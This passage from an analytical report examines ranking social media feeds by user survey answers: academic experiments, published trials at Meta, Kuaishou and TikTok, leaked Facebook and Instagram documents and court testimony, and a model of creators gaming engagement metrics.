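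They also occasionally asked people, in the feed itself, whether reading the platform that day made them feel "angry, sad, or disgusted". The five feeds had no significant effect on the 2,297 answers, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

It is not clear why people rated their experience of the platforms worse. The project's blog post, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that the team did too little user testing, or that more news about the other party is "just kind of a downer". Another possibility is that the new posts came from accounts people did not follow and displaced posts they cared about. Gloomy content is probably not the whole explanation, because the feed that challenged stereotypes left out the most pessimistic and inflammatory posts when adding content, and people rated their experience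 almost as badly.

The two news experiments also differed in how people came across the news. Altay and colleagues asked people to follow particular accounts and turn on notifications, which probably drew their attention to each story. *Add News* added stories to a feed, where people could scroll past them. If this explains the different results, the amount of news in a feed is a poor guide to how much its users know, and a ranker could remove much of it before anyone became less informed.

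Ranking can influence beliefs even without adding news sources. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes a controlled experiment with about 1,500 people in which simple changes to how software samples and orders posts affected what people came to believe. The institute's summary concerns beliefs; whether the changes also affected mood is a separate question.

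### The case for light entertainment

Someone who opens an app after a night shift may be right to want comedy. If the clips help them relax and they are glad they watched, the ranker has met their need, and it would be odd to call this gaming the metric just because they learned nothing about politics.

The experiments partly support this objection, because they provide little evidence that less news makes anyone's life worse. Their quizzes were mostly about national and world politics. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* asked, for example, whether Congress had agreed to temporary funding and whether Venezuela's president had claimed an election victory. Most people can miss such news without it affecting their week. Missing a notice about a bus strike might disrupt their morning, but none of the quizzes covered that kind of information. People may even have learned more they could use from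 the cooking accounts in the study by Altay and colleagues than from the news accounts.

Part of the case for news also concerns other people. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* describes letting readers choose their topics, but raises the concern that too much control would crowd out informative stories and keep news organisations from fulfilling their role in society. A reader could be well off without those stories while the public became less well informed. That would be a harm caused by the feed, but it would not show that the reader's own reports of wellbeing were wrong.

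The objection is weaker on the question of what people can judge. A tired person can tell whether a clip was funny, but not what the ranker left out to make room for it, because they never saw it. They may also want comedy tonight without wanting it every night for a year. A ranker that learns from answers given right after each clip combines the answers from hundreds of such evenings, so the person may get a year of comedy without ever having chosen it.

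### Telling a benefit from gaming

An experiment could randomly assign people to one of three feeds and measure their mood separately from what they know. One group would keep the ordinary feed, another would get a feed ranked by predicted mood, and a third would get the mood-ranked feed with some space reserved for news and practical notices. The researchers would ask about mood both in the app and at random times of day away from it. They would also test what people knew from any source, including local and practical matters that affected them. At the end, they would show people what each feed had included and left out, and ask which one they wanted to keep.

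The benefit would be real if people with the mood-ranked feed felt better when asked at random times, knew as much as before, and still wanted that feed after seeing what it had left out. It would look much more like gaming if their mood improved only in answers given inside the app, or if they were dismayed by what they had missed. If people in the reserved-space group felt just as good and knew more, the mood-ranked feed would have left out useful information unnecessarily.

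Some people might feel better with the mood-ranked feed and still prefer it when fully aware that it left them less informed. The experiment could not show whether they were better off, because that depends on whether knowledge is itself part of wellbeing.

Such an experiment would need roughly 6,300 people in each group to complete the final survey if it simply compared the groups. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, which is about the most that ranking changes usually achieve on wellbeing. Also surveying participants beforehand would reduce the number needed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* cost over $400,000 in recruitment alone and ended with 3,739 final survey responses across six groups.

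Such experiments also face an ethical obstacle. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) observed Twitter users instead of changing their feeds, because experiments like Facebook's manipulate content on a massive scale with unknown consequences for users. Getting consent would reduce this concern, but people who know that a feed is meant to cheer them up may report that it has even if it hasn't.

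Platforms could run this kind of trial far more easily than universities can, and may have done so privately. In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues noted that there was little public information on using user-level surveys to steer content towards outcomes such as wellbeing. They did not know whether companies had run the experiments without publishing the results or whether nobody had run them.

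## Platform trials: what happened when feeds were ranked by survey answers

Several companies have published results from live trials of feeds that use item-level surveys. In these trials, the platform randomly assigns some users to a feed that takes predicted survey answers into account and compares them with users of the ordinary feed.

YouTube was an early adopter. Its emphasis on satisfaction dates from 2015, according to the *YouTube Algorithm Guide* from vidIQ, a company that sells tools to video makers. YouTube asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and uses the ratings to measure "valued watchtime", its term for the time people spend on videos they consider valuable. It also asks anyone who gives one or two stars why they did so. According to Arab News, one update used survey answers to promote the videos that people would rank among the best they had watched recently.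 YouTube's engineers hoped this would prevent the bad feeling that can follow hours of uninspired viewing. YouTube's *Recommendations* page still lists satisfaction surveys among the feedback that shapes its suggestions.

More recent accounts from Meta and Kuaishou describe the models and give results.

### Three questions and their answers

In January 2026, Meta described a model that predicts survey answers for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Meta asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta collects thousands of answers a day and weights them to correct for uneven sampling and non-response.

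Bakhshi and colleagues, also at Meta, built a similar system around *Retentive Relevance*, their name for the survey question about how likely people are to return for similar posts. They collected almost 64,000 answers and tested the resulting model on a large video feed.

Kuaishou's system, EASQ, learns from viewers' answers when the company asks whether they are satisfied with a video. Li and colleagues explain that the company seldom asks because surveys interrupt people. With few surveys and few responses, a million views produce fewer than 100 answers but a million records of how long people watched.

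### How well a model can guess the rest

Meta's Reels model is a small addition to the main ranker. It uses the ranker's existing predictions, such as the chance of a like, and other details about the user and the video to estimate the chance that the user would call the video a match. For training, Meta reduced the five-point scale to two categories.

Meta compared the model with the rule of thumb it had used before to infer people's interests. *Precision*, the share of predicted matches that users agreed were matches, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. *Recall*, the share of real matches that the method found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Overall accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. Together these figures imply that users called about 39% of the videos a match, which gives roughly these results for every 1,000 videos they rated:

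| | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches correctly identified | 178 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 214 | 133 |
| Mismatches wrongly labelled as matches | 191 | 152 |
| Mismatches correctly identified | 417 | 455 |

The old rule was a very weak baseline, slightly less accurate than labelling every video a mismatch, which would have been right about 61% of the time. The new model is clearly better, but more than a third of the videos it labels as matches are actually mismatches.

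The counts also imply a correlation of about 0.4 between the model's labels and users' answers, compared with 0.14 for the old rule. That is higher than the 0.2 that one platform reported as typical at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues, though participants said higher figures were possible in some cases. With a correlation of 0.2, a video whose predicted rating is two standard deviations above average has an expected real rating only 0.4 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.4, the expected real rating is 0.8 standard deviations above average.

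TikTok's model has moderate accuracy too. Yu and colleagues trained it to predict the answer "I don't like it". Given one video that got this answer and one that didn't, the first version scored the disliked video higher 74% of the time and improved versions about 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some people may answer at random, which makes the answers harder to predict and less useful as training data.

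### From a guess to a place in the feed

On Reels, the predicted survey answer goes into the final value function. Videos with high predicted interest get what Meta calls a modest boost, and those with low predicted interest move down. Meta also uses the predictions earlier, to select which videos the ranker scores. An error at that stage is harder to correct later, because the ranker never scores the excluded videos.

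Bakhshi and colleagues published their formula. If p is the predicted probability that someone would say they were likely to return for more, then

final score = base score + boost − demotion

Videos with p above 0.76 get a fixed boost of α, and videos with p below 0.38 get a demotion of β × (0.38 − p). All other videos keep their original score.

Suppose α is 0.10 and β is 0.50. Videos with p = 0.80 and p = 0.95 both gain 0.10, and a video with p = 0.60 is unaffected. A video with p = 0.18 loses 0.10, and one with p = 0.05 loses 0.165.

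As a side effect, the fixed boost limits the damage from large prediction errors. A video that the model wildly overrates gets no more help than one that just clears the threshold. Under a simple weighted sum, the videos with the most extreme predictions would gain the most, and large errors can do the most damage among those videos. The system can still promote bad videos, but it gets no added benefit from searching for ever higher predictions.

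Bakhshi and colleagues set the thresholds so that about 80% of videos scoring above 0.76 would get a favourable answer and about 60% of those scoring below 0.38 would get an unfavourable one. Roughly two in five demotions would therefore be mistakes. They also left neutral answers out of the training data because including them made the model worse at distinguishing favourable answers from unfavourable ones.

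In TikTok's simpler design, Yu and colleagues multiply each predicted survey answer by a weight and add the results to the scores for likes, follows and other behaviour.

Kuaishou's ranker learns continuously from live data, and under ordinary training, a hundred survey answers would have almost no effect beside a million records of behaviour. Li and colleagues therefore gave the survey answers a separate pathway through the model, with a small set of extra parameters in the lower layers and a separate group of subnetworks at the top that learn to rank satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones.

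The two sides share information without overwriting each other:

input to main ranker = main features + survey features (fixed)

input to survey network = main features (fixed) + survey features

"Fixed" means that one side can use the features, but its errors can't change the parameters that produced them. This prevents behavioural data from erasing what the survey pathway has learned and a few survey answers from destabilising the main ranker.

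To let the answers influence the feed, Kuaishou adapted *direct preference optimisation*, a method for training chatbots on people's choices between two responses. When survey answers favour one video over another, training pushes the main ranker to score the preferred video higher, with the survey network as a reference. Only the main ranker orders videos in the live feed.

Nobody can therefore tell from Kuaishou's value function how many likes a satisfied survey answer is worth. Staff choose how strongly the survey affects training, but its influence is spread across the ranker's parameters, so they can't remove it from a live feed by setting one weight to zero.

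Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* reports that Pinterest uses both in-app surveys and independent assessments of content quality, which usually come from people labelling content by hand. These assessments could act as a partial check on the survey answers, since the labellers are not reporting on their own enjoyment.

### What changed in the live trials

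Meta tested the Reels model on more than 10 million users. Bakhshi and colleagues ran their trial for 14 days. Kuaishou ran its trial for seven days in two parts of its app, using 5.1% of the main traffic. A dash in the table means the company did not report the outcome.

| | Reels interest model | Retentive Relevance | Kuaishou, part 1 | Kuaishou, part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable survey answers | +5.4% | – | +0.93% | +0.53% |
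| Unfavourable survey answers | −6.84% | – | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Engagement | +5.2% overall | Likes +0.17% | Watch time +0.56% | Watch time +0.46% |
| Return to the platform | Higher, no figure | Sessions +0.030% | Seven-day measure +0.042% | Seven-day measure +0.043% |
| Rule-breaking or reported content | −0.34% | −1.36% | – | – |

Survey answers improved in every trial that reported them. At Kuaishou, the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied answers rose by 1.6% in one part of the app and 1.7% in the other. People also forwarded about 2% more videos, which was one of the largest changes in behaviour.

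The improvements were small in absolute terms. If the Reels figure is a relative increase and "high" ratings are the same ones Meta counted as matches, the share of videos rated favourably would rise from about 39% to 41%. That is a lot across billions of views, but an individual user might not notice it.

Meta and Kuaishou asked different questions and started from different rankers, so the tenfold difference between their results in the table does not mean that Meta's survey works ten times better. Meta also gave no margins of error for the Reels results, so it is hard to know how precise they are.

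An older Facebook trial, which ran for 15 days in 2020, ranked political posts by predicted answers to "worth your time". Views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to internal documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues. That effect is much larger than most in the table, but it concerns one kind of post, and the outcome was not a survey answer.

### A question designed to predict return

Bakhshi and colleagues designed their question to measure whether people intended to return, drawing on a theory that intentions strongly predict behaviour. They tested how well the answers predicted whether someone would come back the next day, compared with answers to two other survey questions. They gave a model four weeks of each person's activity and other details, then added the person's answer to one of the three questions. Someone counted as having returned if they watched more than a minimal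 number of recommended videos.

| Information given to the model | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Activity and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus likelihood of returning for similar posts | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus match with interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Plus "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% | 73.2% |

The question about returning improved predictions considerably, and the other two made no statistically significant difference. We would expect people's expectations about returning to predict whether they return, so this result doesn't make the question a better measure of whether the video was good for them. Someone who wants to spend less time on the app but knows they will be back tomorrow could honestly answer "very likely" and still say the video was barely worth their time.

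Within a type of content, users' average answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.63. The correlation was stronger for subjects such as learning and home projects, and weaker for subjects such as celebrities and fashion. The platform's choice of question could therefore make a real difference to which celebrity videos it promotes.

A survey answer that predicts whether people return won't necessarily help bring them back. People who open the app every day may answer "very likely" whatever video they have just seen, in which case the answer would identify loyal users rather than videos that make people loyal. The live trial is a better test because it changed the videos people saw. Sessions per user rose by 0.030% (95% confidence interval 0.004% to 0.056%), or three extra sessions in every 10,000. The increase may be small partly because the ranking formula leaves many scores unchanged.

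The Reels trial used the interest question, which added nothing to the prediction of next-day return, yet Meta reports that the model improved retention in every use it tried. A question can therefore help bring people back even if individual answers do not predict who will return, so the poor result for "worth your time" does not show that ranking by it would fail.

Yu and colleagues report that, in their experience at TikTok, the share of favourable survey answers correlates strongly with the number of daily active users. Something else, such as a popular new feature, could raise both. Participants at the workshop were more cautious, saying that some survey predictions correlated with long-term retention and others did not, depending on the wording, the time scale and whether retention meant views or sessions.

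Companies have a lot of freedom in choosing survey questions and definitions of retention. A team that tries ten questions and several definitions will probably find a pair that correlate, and can then present growth as evidence that users are satisfied. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. But once a team has picked a question because its answers predict whether users return, a rise in retention is no longer independent evidence that the question measures what is good for users.

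### Judging a ranker by its own survey

The Reels and Kuaishou trials measured success partly with the same survey question used to train the ranker. This reasonably tests whether the model works, since a model that predicts poorly might not improve the answers at all, but it cannot show whether the answers improved for the right reason.

The new feed may have changed who answered the survey, or favoured videos that people rate well immediately and forget an hour later. A change in who answered is less likely on Reels, which uses random sampling, than at Kuaishou, where people have to watch for a while before they see the question. But random sampling doesn't help detect videos that people regret later, because the survey appears right after the video.

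A stronger design trains the ranker on one measure and checks it with another. Facebook did something like this in 2022 when it added predictions of whether users would dislike a post, based partly on clicks on the "X" that hides it. According to internal documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues, "worth your time" answers rose by 3.3%, and answers that a post helped people understand political issues rose by 3.9%. Inflammatory posts that were spreading widely fell by 8% to 10%.

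In that trial, the new predictions were not trained on the survey. The question about understanding is especially relevant because a feed that replaced informative posts with pleasant but trivial ones would probably score badly on it. But the answers are self-reported, and people may feel they understand an issue better without knowing more about it.

Kuaishou has also tested a ranker that learns only from behaviour, not survey data. *Uncertainty as Remedy* describes how the company gives more weight in training to videos on which its predictions conflict, for example when it predicts that people will watch for a long time but not press like. The company reports that this brought the ranking closer to users' questionnaire answers. If so, a platform could improve reported satisfaction without making the survey a target, and keep the survey as a check.

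### Fewer reports and dismissals

The companies' best evidence that they are not just collecting nicer survey answers is that users complained less. In the Retentive Relevance trial, "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%, other negative feedback by 1.5% and reported content by 1.36%. These effects are much larger than the effect on sessions, and the estimate for reports is precise (±0.11). Bakhshi and colleagues argue that better experiences, better content and growth can go together.

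TikTok found the same pattern. After it launched its survey model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and survey ratings of videos as inappropriate by 2.06%. Reporting a video takes deliberate effort, so a fall in reports is harder to dismiss than a rise in satisfied survey answers. The pattern is also more convincing because two companies found it using different questions.

However, these measures are not fully independent of the models. The Retentive Relevance model's inputs include indicators of negative feedback, so it may have learned to demote videos that people would report or dismiss. Users would still benefit, but a platform could get much of this benefit by predicting complaints directly, as Facebook did in 2022.

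Complaints are also a poor measure of low-information content. People report videos they find offensive or misleading, but few would report a clip of a dog falling asleep. A feed that replaced useful videos with clips like that could receive fewer complaints and better ratings, and none of the published outcomes would measure the loss.

Meta's description of its Reels model offers some evidence against this picture. Meta says the model delivers more high-quality niche videos and fewer generic ones that rank well only because they are popular. Easy pleasures such as videos of sleeping dogs have broad appeal, so a ranker that exploited them might be expected to deliver more generic videos. But "niche" and "high-quality" are Meta's own categories, and a niche video can be about celebrity gossip or plumbing. To settle the matter, a platform would have to publish how much news, instruction and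 practical help appeared in each version of the feed.

Company staff ran and wrote up all of these trials, and the systems they describe went into use. Because companies have little reason to write papers about surveys that failed, the published results probably make survey-based ranking look more reliable than it is. The workshop's remark that some survey models did not correlate with retention also suggests this.

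### Short trials and slow effects

Early results can reverse. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer penalties for low-quality content, such as clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with views up by about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group.

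Both cases concern quality scores rather than surveys, and in both, users came to favour better content over time. A survey-based feed might likewise do more good than a 14-day trial suggests. It could also do worse, if people enjoy easy videos at first and then tire of them. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish longer-term value for users. TikTok did measure the long-term effect of one improvement to its survey model. It withdrew the improvement from some users and found that it had raised retention by 0.01%.

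None of the three recent trials measured general wellbeing. The workshop's estimate that the effect on it is typically below 0.05 standard deviations is the best guide to what they might have found. In one of the tests behind that estimate, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 to evaluate a major change meant to encourage meaningful contact between users. Those with the new ranking reported the same general wellbeing as a group that had kept the old one for six months.

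Even satisfaction with the platform is hard to improve. The same change increased the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction with Facebook by only 0.5%. An internal Facebook document described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions."

Specific experiences are easier to change than overall wellbeing. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but general wellbeing did not change. One platform at the workshop reported that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it quite difficult to make people happier overall.

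A few percent more "satisfied" answers about individual videos may therefore have no measurable effect on how people's lives are going. This weakens any claim that survey-ranked feeds have made users better off. It also weakens the claim that gaming has made them much worse off on average, since a large drop would have been easier to detect than a small gain.

Cunningham and colleagues point out, however, that an average change of 1% across all users might really be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Several platforms said they often saw large differences in effects between countries, age groups, and frequent and occasional users, while others found most effects fairly uniform. Only the companies have the data to check how much the effects of ranking feeds by survey answers vary between users.

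## Company records: wellbeing goals inside Facebook and Instagram

Published trials mostly describe rankers that companies chose to keep. Leaked documents and court testimony show more of the arguments behind such choices, including arguments within Facebook and Instagram about users' wellbeing.

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank its News Feed by *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. It said the change would improve wellbeing, and it started from research on what makes people feel better, but it optimised a metric that the research had not tested. MSI counted comments, reactions and shares and did not record anyone's mood, so the problems that followed are not a case of gaming survey answers.

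### The research Facebook cited

A month before the change, Facebook researchers Ginsberg and Burke (2017) reviewed the evidence on social media and wellbeing. In *Hard Questions*, they distinguished passive use, such as scrolling through posts, from active use, such as messaging friends and commenting on their posts. In one experiment they cited, researchers randomly assigned some University of Michigan students to read Facebook for ten minutes and others to post or chat with friends there. The students who read were in a worse mood by the end of the day.

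Another study, which Facebook conducted with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University, found that people who sent or received more messages and comments reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support. The link was stronger for close friends, and broadcasting status updates was not enough. Ginsberg and Burke also cited a study in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health.

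Facebook's wellbeing researchers championed the change to the feed, according to Fortune (2019). Later studies make the distinction between active and passive use look less reliable. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, passive use was associated with better wellbeing for about 46% of the adolescents and worse wellbeing for about 10%, with little or no link for the rest. *Social Media Use and Well-being With Bipolar Disorder During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports no consensus in the wider literature.

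### Turning friendship into points

Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed at the time, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). He wrote that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show them higher in the feed. Publishers and businesses whose posts drew few comments or reactions would lose the most reach. Facebook would also keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

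*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the internal points system from documents the Wall Street Journal reviewed.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

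Suppose a photograph of a friend's new baby gets 40 likes and 4 significant comments, for 160 points. An article that starts an argument gets 5 likes, 10 angry reactions and 20 significant comments, for 655 points. The article scores higher unless the multiplier for friends is more than four times the one for strangers. The research had found benefits from talking to close friends, but the points system could give an insulting comment as many points as a kind one.

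Facebook also had a business reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared people might eventually stop using the service. Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected time spent to fall. An employee in an internal training video saw no conflict between the two motives: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." That may be true in the long run, but a count of interactions could measure only whether people were interacting more.

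### What users, publishers and staff reported

By the company's behavioural measures, the change worked. In tests from August 2018, time spent fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. According to one memo, users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

The survey results were weaker. When Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse. The holdout survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing. According to another internal document, from 2019, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the change had little or no significant effect on whether people thought their feed showed them the people who mattered to them, a question close to MSI's stated purpose.

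Publishers and political parties complained that the new ranking rewarded anger. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's posts on self-care and animals, meanwhile, did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

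BuzzFeed had an interest in the outcome, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. But Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints elsewhere. In an internal report from April 2019, they described one Polish party whose social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers also noted complaints from Taiwan and India.

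These are people's own explanations of what they did, and parties may find it convenient to blame an algorithm for their attacks. Hagey and Horwitz also report that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and social issues rose by 43% in the 15 months after the autumn 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, though the clashes could account for much of that rise. The complaints are more credible because Facebook's own data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the new system rewarded.

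The wellbeing survey would have missed much of any such shift, because users in the holdout also saw whatever angrier posts publishers made.

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that any optimisation gets exploited in some ways and that the company had a team to find and limit the damage.

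### Changing the weights

Facebook staff proposed several repairs. One was to weaken a part of the ranker that favoured posts likely to attract comments and shares as they passed down long chains of users. Early tests suggested that doing this for political and health posts would limit the spread of false content, and Facebook did so in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg about extending the change. By her account, he was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", even though Facebook had introduced the MSI metric for the sake of wellbeing.

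The weights for emoji reactions went through a longer series of changes. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) report these weights in likes, based on internal documents.

| Period | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping "like" and so indicated a stronger impression, but that impression could be negative. Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to click "angry" to express dislike, although the click would make Facebook show similar posts more often. In a message that Nieman Lab (2021) reproduces, one staff member asked whether the weights would lead to more controversial than agreeable content. In 2019, data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political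 misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news.

The Cato Institute objects that the Washington Post's headline exaggerated the role of anger, because people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". This is a fair point about the feed as a whole, but "angry" could still matter a great deal for the posts where it was concentrated, which included some of the most harmful ones.

When Facebook set the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and one document recorded no change in how active they were. Staff had been proposing the change since 2019.

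Another discovery from 2019 resembles the heavy-tailed cases in the theory of proxies. An average post had a ranking score of a few hundred, but scores had no cap, and a few posts reached a billion. Facebook demoted some harmful posts by halving their scores, but a post with a billion points would still have had 500 million, enough to stay at the top of the feed.

### Good for the world, bad for the world

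Facebook also tried ranking by survey answers, which is closer to the kind of feed that could game reported wellbeing. In July 2020 the company said publicly that it was using surveys, along with actions such as hiding and reporting posts, to predict what people did not want to see (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal*, 2019, updated 2020).

That year it also asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". According to an internal document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the answers were meant to support models that would demote posts and reduce unwanted negative experiences. Users rated the posts that reached the most people worse than average. This suggested that a ranking system built on engagement was giving its widest reach to posts that many users thought harmful, though it did not show that posts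 spread because they were bad for the world.

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that a team used the answers to train a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world", and demoted those posts. In early tests, people saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The team's summary called the results "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions".

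The team then tried demoting more posts, but less strongly. This version left more objectionable posts in the feed than the first, but it did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never changed News Feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent, and that the newspaper's sources did not make the decisions.

The published account doesn't give the size of either effect, so readers can't compare the reduction in harmful content that the company gave up with the fall in visits it avoided. Facebook's long-run holdout on content quality suggests that the fall might not have lasted. Fewer visits also don't show that the stronger version was bad for users. People may have been coming back for quarrels they thought harmful, or they may have enjoyed posts that other people considered harmful.

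The question was not about the user's own wellbeing, since a funny but cruel video might cheer someone up and still strike them as bad for the world. The episode shows how a survey used in ranking can lose influence when it conflicts with retention. If a company adopts only the versions of a survey-based ranker that keep people coming back, the survey only helps it choose among those versions, and the company rejects any feed that serves users better but brings fewer visits.

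### Instagram's surveys in court

In 2026, witnesses in several US trials testified about Instagram's internal research. Much of the testimony came from Arturo Béjar, who led a safety team at Meta, Facebook's parent company, from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant in 2019.

In New Mexico, Béjar testified about a survey called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, or BEEF. Newsmax's *Ex-Meta Exec* (2026), citing the New York Post, reports that 16.3% of users in one round of the survey said they had seen nudity or sexual activity on Instagram within a week. Meta publicly reported that such material made up 0.02% to 0.03% of views. Béjar called the public figures misleading. Meta responded that its public reports cover content its rules forbid, and that those rules must be precise to be enforceable at scale.

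The two figures can both be right. Suppose 0.025% of views contain such material, spread evenly among users, and someone sees 100 posts a day. Their chance of seeing at least one such post in a week is

1 − (1 − 0.00025)^700 ≈ 16%

Over 30 days the same feed would give a chance of about 53%. In practice exposure is probably uneven, and users may report images that the rules allow, so a ratio between the two numbers, like the "100 times" in IBTimes UK's *Meta Under Fire After Whistleblower Claims 100 Times More Teens Saw Graphic…*, needs care. But the survey is the more relevant measure for wellbeing, because a tiny share of views can reach many people, and the survey counts people who had the experience, even if the content broke no rule.

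A similar problem with denominators arose over Take a Break, an Instagram feature that prompts people to stop scrolling. When it launched in December 2021, Mosseri wrote that in early tests more than 90% of teenagers who turned it on kept it on. The Jerusalem Post reports that in August 2026, at a federal trial in Oakland, California, he acknowledged that a low single-digit percentage of teenagers had used it before it became the default in 2024. Both claims would be true if, for example, 30 of every 1,000 teenagers turned it on and 28 of them kept it on.

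Mosseri testified that most teenagers "didn't want it" but that the company had gone ahead anyway. According to Fortune (2026), he also objected to the focus on one feature when Instagram had launched many for safety and wellbeing. People inside the company already knew about the effect of defaults. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 Meta document, quoted in a Massachusetts lawsuit, which reported that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default.

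Twenty-nine states brought the Oakland case, alleging that Meta designed its products to keep young people on them and misled the public about safety. According to Fortune (2026), Béjar told the court that performance reviews and pay for staff on user-facing products depended mostly on user numbers and time spent. In NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026), he said Meta's culture made safety and wellbeing features "practically impossible to deliver". If he is right about pay, staff had a strong reason to favour the retention metric whenever it conflicted with a wellbeing survey.

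Meta denies the states' allegations, says they have taken evidence out of context, and points to its spending on safety. In a separate trial in Los Angeles, a plaintiff's lawyer asked questions suggesting that executives had weighed growth against wellbeing when debating beauty filters in 2019 (Swift, 2026, *Instagram chief defends youth protections in California addictive-design trial*). Mosseri told that court that profitable decisions that harm people's wellbeing are bad for the company in the long run (Newsday, 2026).

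Press accounts of this testimony do not appear to identify a launch that Instagram approved or rejected because of BEEF answers. The leaked documents contain a closer example, a 2020 experiment cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Instagram compared users who had recent product changes with a holdout group that did not. Just as many users with the changes reported bullying, but they described it as less severe. The company therefore used a bad-experience survey to evaluate changes it had already made, but the experiment does not show that the answers decided whether to launch them.

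### How creators adapt to a metric

When publishers learned what kind of content scored well on MSI, they made more of it. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a contest between creators. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality, which users value, and into tricks such as sensational wording, which they dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks take less effort. The platform shows each user the most engaging item that the user would prefer to leaving the platform.

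In one version of the model,

engagement = quality + tricks

value to the user = quality − tricks / t + α

cost to the creator = quality + γ × tricks

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, α is the value of an item made with no effort, and γ, which is less than 1, is the cost of tricks relative to quality. A creator earns 1 when the platform shows their item.

Suppose t = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0.1. A creator who uses only quality needs 2 units of it to reach an engagement of 2. Those units cost more than the prize, although they would give the user a value of 3. Another creator can reach the same engagement with 0.5 units of quality and 1.5 units of tricks, at a cost of 0.65. The user then gets a value of zero, which is just enough to stay.

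Without some quality, the second creator's many tricks would drive the user away. Immorlica and colleagues prove that, when users are alike and tricks take effort, items with more tricks are at least as high in quality as items with fewer. A platform therefore can't find gaming just by looking for low-quality posts. In some cases in the model, ranking by engagement leaves users worse off than picking at random from the items they would accept.

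Quality can fall when tricks take more effort. If γ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in the example, the highest quality a creator can provide while keeping the user falls from about 0.82 to 0.33, because tricks use up more of the creator's limited effort. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that publishing the ranking metric might therefore raise quality, since creators would spend less effort working out how to game it. But the user gets zero value at both levels of γ, because the extra quality only offsets extra tricks.

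Immorlica and colleagues tested the link between tricks and quality using survey answers from 1,730 Twitter users. They measured tricks by how angry readers thought a tweet's author was, and quality by the tweet's number of favourites. The correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one, where it was close to zero for non-political tweets. These correlations are weak, and favourites are a doubtful measure of quality, since angry tweets may collect more of them just because anger attracts engagement.

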